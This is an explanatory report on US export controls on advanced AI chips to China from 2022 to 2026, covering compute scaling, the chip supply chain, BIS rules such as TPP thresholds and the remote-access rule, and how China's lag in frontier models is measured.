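# US chip export controls and how far China trails in frontier AI

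## Why advanced AI depends on a few restricted chips and machines

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a government licence before sending advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says officials wanted to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including military ones. Four years later Chinese developers still trail the best US models, but only by months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

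Nobody can observe what would have happened without the export controls. Some people therefore conclude from China's short lag that the controls failed, while others conclude that the controls are the reason China lags at all.

The main US developers, usually called labs, are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The main Chinese labs are DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook US stock markets in January 2025; Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models); Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company (Qwen); and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). Z.ai and a smaller Chinese developer, MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to disclose computing costs that most labs keep private.

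### What computing power does

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the parameters to reduce the error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that the model is the right size and has enough data:

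loss ∝ (compute)^−0.05

With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11 percent. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. Progress from scale alone is therefore predictable and very expensive, since each equal step needs a multiple of the previous budget.

The same paper contains the rule of thumb that analysts still use for the size of a training run:

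training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. To process a token, the model performs a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires a second pass, backwards through the model, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4 more. The rule counts only "active" parameters because many recent models consist of separate "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, likewise counts only the experts in use. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues judged this small for their models, but it grows with the length of the text.

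Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-R1, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), at roughly six operations per active parameter per token. An H800, a chip that Nvidia adapted for China after the first controls, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 30 percent of that peak, a realistic figure for a large run, training would take about 3.1 million chip-hours, or about nine weeks on 2,000 chips.

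That is not many chips, but a lab uses most of its research compute to test new methods, generate artificial training data and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on the final runs of released models. They put the share at 23 percent for MiniMax, out of $141 million over a year, and at 12 percent for Z.ai, out of $216 million, based on the Hong Kong filings. At the rental prices they assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the nine-week run above would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, a chip shortage first limits how many ideas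 a lab can test.

The remaining use is inference, or serving users. It needs no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter instead of the 6 needed in training, but a popular product generates an enormous number of tokens. OpenAI has around a billion users, and it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some training also uses inference. In reinforcement learning, the method behind "reasoning" models, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

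Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide; DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI found that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with the rest held by cloud companies and other users.

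### From design to data centre

Each of these chips depends on companies in several countries, and at some stages one or two companies hold nearly the whole market.

American companies do most of the design work, which is the first step in making an AI chip. The four largest designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. They use specialised software to design their circuits. Most of the companies that sell this software are also American, including Cadence and Synopsys, according to Wccftech. Germany's Siemens sells it too. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs the Ascend line, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

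Designers then send their plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity, meaning capacity to make 3-to-5-nanometre chips. These numbers are labels for manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, listed South Korea's Samsung as the only other company able to make chips at 5 nanometres and below at scale, and placed SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 7 nanometres.

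A foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. China cannot buy them, but it buys many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers bought 41 percent of the systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. The most capable deep ultraviolet machines are the immersion type, which pass the light through water to sharpen the image. The Dutch government has imposed its own export limits since 2023, according to AP's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. A factory also needs equipment to deposit and etch layers of material, and US companies such as Applied Materials are major suppliers.

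AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from a separate industry. An AI processor can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so manufacturers place stacks of HBM right beside it. HBM is made by SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging was the bottleneck for the whole industry in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and shortages are likely to last through 2027.

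Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced wafers, because phones and PCs need those too. Even without export controls, a Chinese chip designer would have had to outbid Nvidia for scarce memory and packaging.

Server makers combine the finished chips, often eight to a server, with ordinary processors and fast network links. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Taiwanese and American companies such as Foxconn and Dell assemble many of the world's AI servers, and China has its own large server maker, Inspur.

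The servers go into data centres, where electricity and cooling limit how many can run. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of this hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Customers can also rent chips located on another continent, without any chip crossing a border. US rules did not restrict this "remote access" for Chinese customers until November 2026.

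### How an export control works in law

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses and has separate categories for electronics and computers. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use.

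Companies can still sell items that require a licence if BIS approves the sale. BIS can refuse nearly every application, approve nearly all of them or decide case by case, and it can change its policy without changing the list. From November 2020 to April 2021, when both Huawei and SMIC were under restrictions, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth $41.9 billion for sales to SMIC, according to data that the Congressional Research Service (2022) reported. It returned 65 applications without action.

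Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and anyone selling to them needs a licence even for many items that other Chinese firms can buy freely. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed business with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

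According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the delivery address is in another country such as Malaysia, and BIS confirmed that reading in May 2026. McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the rule does not stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire's example is Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, which could buy chips without a licence although its parent is on the Entity List.

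US export controls can reach a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan only because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself the product of US technology, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed its own chips and TSMC made them, so no American company was a party to the sale. But TSMC's factories ran on US equipment and software, so TSMC needed a US licence to fill Huawei's orders, and Huawei lost access to the world's best foundry.

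In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking machines and to HBM, which brought in the South Korean memory makers. It exempted countries that adopt matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The reach of US law therefore depends on American tools being hard to replace and on allied governments cooperating.

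### Two accounts of what the controls have done

Those who think the controls have worked point to the US lead in compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab with a tenth of the chips trains smaller models and, because most research compute goes to experiments, also tests fewer ideas. The labs with the most compute produced many of the field's main advances, including reasoning models. Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese labs have stayed close because the controls came late and could be evaded. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, smuggled them and rented them abroad, and they trained their models on the outputs of American ones. But stockpiled chips become outdated, and a lab that copies a model has to wait for someone else to build it first. Meanwhile, US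 companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and AI is starting to speed up AI research, which favours the labs that can run the most of it. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. The controls also did not cause China's drive to make its own chips, since Beijing had already set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014.

The rival account is that the controls gained a lead of a few months but created a stronger competitor. Short of chips, DeepSeek devised methods that reduced the compute needed to train and run models. It trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI's admittedly speculative figure for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, is ten times higher. A lab with little compute has every reason to try radical shortcuts, while one with a huge training run at stake tends to keep to proven methods. The lab can apply these savings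 to every chip it later obtains, and it would keep them even if the controls were lifted. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia chips, Huawei may win their orders, gaining the revenue and experienced customers that a young chip industry lacks. The United States loses those sales, along with the leverage that came from Chinese dependence on American products.

Both accounts can be partly right, and the balance depends on how much compute the controls take away and how much efficiency labs gain in response. What a lab can achieve depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the controls cut a lab's compute to a tenth and scarcity leads it to do three times as much with each chip, it ends up with 30 percent of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. If they cut its compute by half and scarcity leads it to double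 its efficiency, its effective compute is unchanged. These efficiency gains help the lab catch up with US rivals only if those rivals don't copy them, and DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish many of their methods.

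## What US rules have barred, from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has revised its export rules of 7 October 2022 many times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The early versions left some fast chips legal to export, and Nvidia twice designed new products to stay within the limits.

### October 2022: fast chips with fast connections

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. It had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

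Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A typical AI chip handles twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set both thresholds with the A100 in mind.

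Connections between chips matter because no single chip can train a large model. A lab spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every batch, and slow links leave them idle.

Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed but slowed the links between them. It introduced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 the following spring, both with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was as fast as the H100 in the arithmetic used for AI. It scored 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but needed no licence because its links were too slow for the rule to apply. Labs could reduce the effect of slow links by having chips exchange data while they computed. For about a year, Chinese labs could therefore legally buy chips nearly as good as any in the world.

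Chinese companies could also use the restricted chips themselves, as long as the chips stayed outside China. The first rule covered shipments to China, and BIS did not extend it to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries until November 2023. Renting the chips was also legal. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules do not cover computing power supplied over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

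The October 2022 rule also required a licence to supply US chipmaking equipment to any Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or advanced types of memory chip. Americans needed a licence to work for such a factory or service its equipment. Factories making older kinds of chip could keep buying US equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule before asking for comments. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the notice that revised the chip rules a year later, summarises the objections. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the US acting alone and would keep the controls narrow. Companies asked for longer notice in future, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese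 buyers time to stock up on machines and parts.

### October 2023: total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which made the H800's slow links irrelevant. It kept the figure of 4,800 for arithmetic and gave the measure a name and a precise definition:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. That counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheets already count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in bit length, the longer one is used. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Many chips also have a mode that doubles the advertised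 speed by skipping zeros, which BIS ignores.

Nvidia lists the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the zero-skipping mode, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia's published figures for the other Hopper chips give the following results:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4,800 or more? |
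|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes |

A company could easily have evaded a limit on TPP alone by splitting a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4,800, for the customer to wire together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density reaches 5.92.

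BIS created an intermediate band below those limits for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller could ship these to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days.

Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid even the notification requirement. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400. Its die has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below 3.2.

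### Why the H20 suits serving better than training

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but somewhat faster memory. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter from memory, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic, and the H20 is about 6.7 times slower than the H100. The nine-week training run on 2,000 H800s described earlier would take more than a year on 2,000 H20s. To finish in nine weeks, a lab would need about 13,400 H20s.

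Serving users depends heavily on memory bandwidth. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token. The chip can share each reading among several users by applying the parameter to one token from each of their conversations. With 8-bit parameters, each byte read then supports two operations per conversation. The H20 can perform 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed until it serves about 37 conversations at once. Up to that number, the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100.

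An H100's total output keeps rising until it handles about 295 conversations at once, so a busy service can still get more out of it. But the calculation leaves out the model's stored record of each conversation. The chip must also read that record for every token, and each conversation has its own. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, while reading a long prompt favours the H100 because the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together, as in training.

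BIS had chosen to restrict chips by their arithmetic speed when large training runs were the main worry. Reasoning models weakened the case for that measure, because much of their training is inference, which the H20 does well.

The October 2023 rule also required licences for chips going to dozens of countries other than China. BIS intended to approve most of those sales, but it would normally refuse any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rule took effect on 17 November, although Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the limits to its data-centre chips from 23 October.

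### Machines from allies, and memory

US limits on chipmaking machines could achieve little if Dutch and Japanese companies filled the orders that US companies had to refuse. The Dutch government had never licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, but ASML could still sell older machines there. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September, and a year later it added two older immersion models that the United States had already begun to restrict.

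Chinese factories therefore had most of a year after October 2022 to order machines from allied countries they might soon be unable to buy. The less advanced deep ultraviolet machines remained legal afterwards. Some in Washington want to go further. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions the proposed MATCH Act as one attempt to cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment.

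In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. The rule required a licence for memory with a bandwidth density, meaning a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every kind of HBM then in production exceeded that limit. In the same package BIS restricted more types of chipmaking machine and added 140 names to the Entity List.

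The memory limit did not apply to HBM that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor. Chinese customers could still buy HBM inside an Nvidia H20, but Huawei could not buy the same memory for its own processors. The rule therefore hindered China's chip designers more than its AI labs, at least at first.

### A worldwide licensing rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials worried that China could obtain chips through third countries and that the largest data centres might end up outside the United States and its closest allies.

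The rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced refusal. Most of the remaining countries received an allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could build beyond the allowance. A law-firm summary on JD Supra describes separate approvals for companies based in allied countries, which could build in most of the world, and for companies based elsewhere. BIS also proposed to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models, its first such rule for a model instead of a chip.

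Companies and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. They remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which later caused problems.

A less prominent rule from the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, stayed in force. It requires a foundry such as TSMC to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. Before that, a Chinese company could order a chip through an intermediary and describe it as something harmless.

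### The H20 ban and the H200 approval

The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 without publishing a rule. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, along with any chip that matched its memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. The TPP measure had covered neither feature. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

The ban lasted about three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard against it, and that in July the administration assured Nvidia it could resume sales. AMD received the same assurance for its MI308, another chip slowed down for China. In August the US government said it would take 15 percent of the revenue.

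Trump made the next, much larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, which the same administration had banned eight months earlier.

BIS carried out the decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these applications, but it would now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, though the MI325X's TPP is very close to 21,000. The limits exclude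 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, since a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

The conditions were strict on paper:

- The chip had to be on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia could not design a new one to sit just under the limits.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of units shipped to US customers.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
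- The buyer had to screen its own customers, including those who used the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect the 25 percent payment. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and BIS would still presume refusal for shipments sent straight from there to China, so the chips had to enter the United States first. The government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), and Trump called the payment a tariff.

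The administration argued that sales to China would help American companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument resembles the rival account of the controls described earlier, in which each lost Nvidia sale is an opportunity for Huawei.

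Under the new policy, BIS would consider an H200 for Alibaba's data centre in China case by case, but it would still presume refusal if Alibaba wanted the same chip for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

### China's own curbs on Nvidia chips

By then the Chinese government was also restricting purchases. In July 2025, soon after the H20 returned to the market, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, which made the suspicion easier to justify. Nvidia denied that there was one. Officials then pressed companies to avoid the H20. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

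Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese customs officers were refusing the H200. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved purchases by several large companies. Beijing seems to have wanted to preserve demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers without leaving its best AI labs short of chips.

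These curbs make it harder to estimate the effect of the American controls. From the second half of 2025, a Chinese company that did not buy Nvidia chips allowed under US rules may have been following its own government's wishes.

### The May 2026 memo on Blackwell sales

Blackwell chips remained off limits in China, but some Chinese companies could apparently buy them elsewhere because of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In January 2025, BIS moved that requirement for the strongest chips into the rule's new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the system, so sellers could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too.

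Trump administration officials feared that companies such as Alibaba had used the gap to buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries, according to Stanciuc. They also feared that Chinese companies had used it to have AI chips made at TSMC.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It stated that the 2023 licence requirement still applied and that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered Chinese-owned buyers. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips. BIS did not, however, order legitimate data-centre operators to switch off equipment they already had.

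China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers were calmer because they saw the memo as a clarification of existing law (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). They were right about the text, but sellers had been unsure for about a year whether BIS would enforce that law, and large shipments of Blackwell chips went to the rest of the world during that year.

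### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent remote access to advanced chips. The United States first restricted this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, when the *Federal Register* published it. News reports give different dates because BIS dated its press release 15 November and filed the text the next day.

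BIS restricted the chips according to how their owner would use them, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A company now needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. This applies anywhere in the world. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence then. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

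"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one. The limit is low for a frontier lab, but a Chinese lab could still do useful work below it. With 750 rented H100s, it could complete the nine-week training run from the earlier example in about 24 weeks. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit.

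BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, so Chinese online retailers and social media companies can still rent large numbers of chips for that purpose. The same chips can train language models, so enforcement will depend on data-centre operators knowing what their customers are running. BIS will also judge licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal when a Chinese subsidiary tries to buy a Blackwell chip.

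To curb smuggling, the same rule now requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to place orders with foreign foundries. Four days after the new rule took effect, BIS moved to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had built data centres for Chinese customers, on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

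Data-centre operators may contest parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. An operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 advice in its defence.

### The dispute over who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and asks other departments for comments.

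Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that the Commerce Department blocked action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, sided with Bessent. McGuire called the arrangement unprecedented and concluded that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". He favours tighter controls, but the wording of the press release is hard to explain otherwise. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported days earlier that Commerce was completing the rule under criticism, which suggests that the department gave in late.

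The same department decides on individual licences, so a rule that allows case-by-case decisions can be strict or lenient depending on which officials prevail in the disagreement.

### Why Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China that same week, although the January policy still allowed the sales. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the third quarter. Its forecast included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

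Sales of that size show that Chinese demand had not disappeared, so political risk is the likelier reason. Huang, who had lobbied Trump to permit sales to China, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. The White House had just overruled the department that issued Nvidia's licences, and Congress was asking how Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia also had little revenue at stake, since the Chinese sales made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Xinhua reported. The board reinstated Huang within two weeks, so the decision may not be permanent.

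### Which controls, and when

Morrison Foerster describes the history since 2022 as a progressive expansion, with some fits and starts. That is true of the range of products, countries and uses that the rules cover. It is not true of the best chip that a lab in China could legally import:

| Period | Best Hopper chip on legal sale in China | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to October 2023 | H800 | 15,832 |
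| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | None | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, though Beijing discouraged it | 2,368 |
| January to November 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |
| Since November 2026 | None, by Nvidia's choice | – |

The controls were therefore several policies of very different strictness, so any claim about their effect has to specify a date and allow for the time between buying a chip and releasing a model. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, when the H20 was the best Hopper chip on legal sale in China. But DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. R1's success is much better evidence about the weak 2022 rule than about the stricter one that replaced it.

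## How far Chinese models trail, and how the lag is measured

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched many of its benchmark scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That gap was the backward-looking lag in January, meaning how long ago the US frontier had reached the level of the best Chinese model. It was also the forward-looking lag in September, meaning how long Chinese labs would take to reach the US frontier of that time. Nobody can know the forward-looking lag until a Chinese lab catches up, so most published estimates are backward-looking, and "the lag" below means the backward-looking lag.

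The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal if both countries' labs improve at the same steady pace. If US labs speed up, the forward-looking lag grows at once, while the backward-looking lag grows only later, as Chinese labs take longer to reach each new level.

The lag also depends on the timing of model releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model, so estimates made at a launch show it near its lowest point.

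### From test scores to a single number

Testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or software repairs. A benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because at first hardly any model can do the tasks and later almost every model can. To track progress for longer, analysts combine many benchmarks into an index.

The simplest kind is a weighted average. The best-known one is the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and chooses the index's tests and their weights. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter.

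The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing centre, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

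This is the logistic function. It gives 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, approaching 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty and 0 percent as it falls below. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability.

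CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, at 1260:

ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

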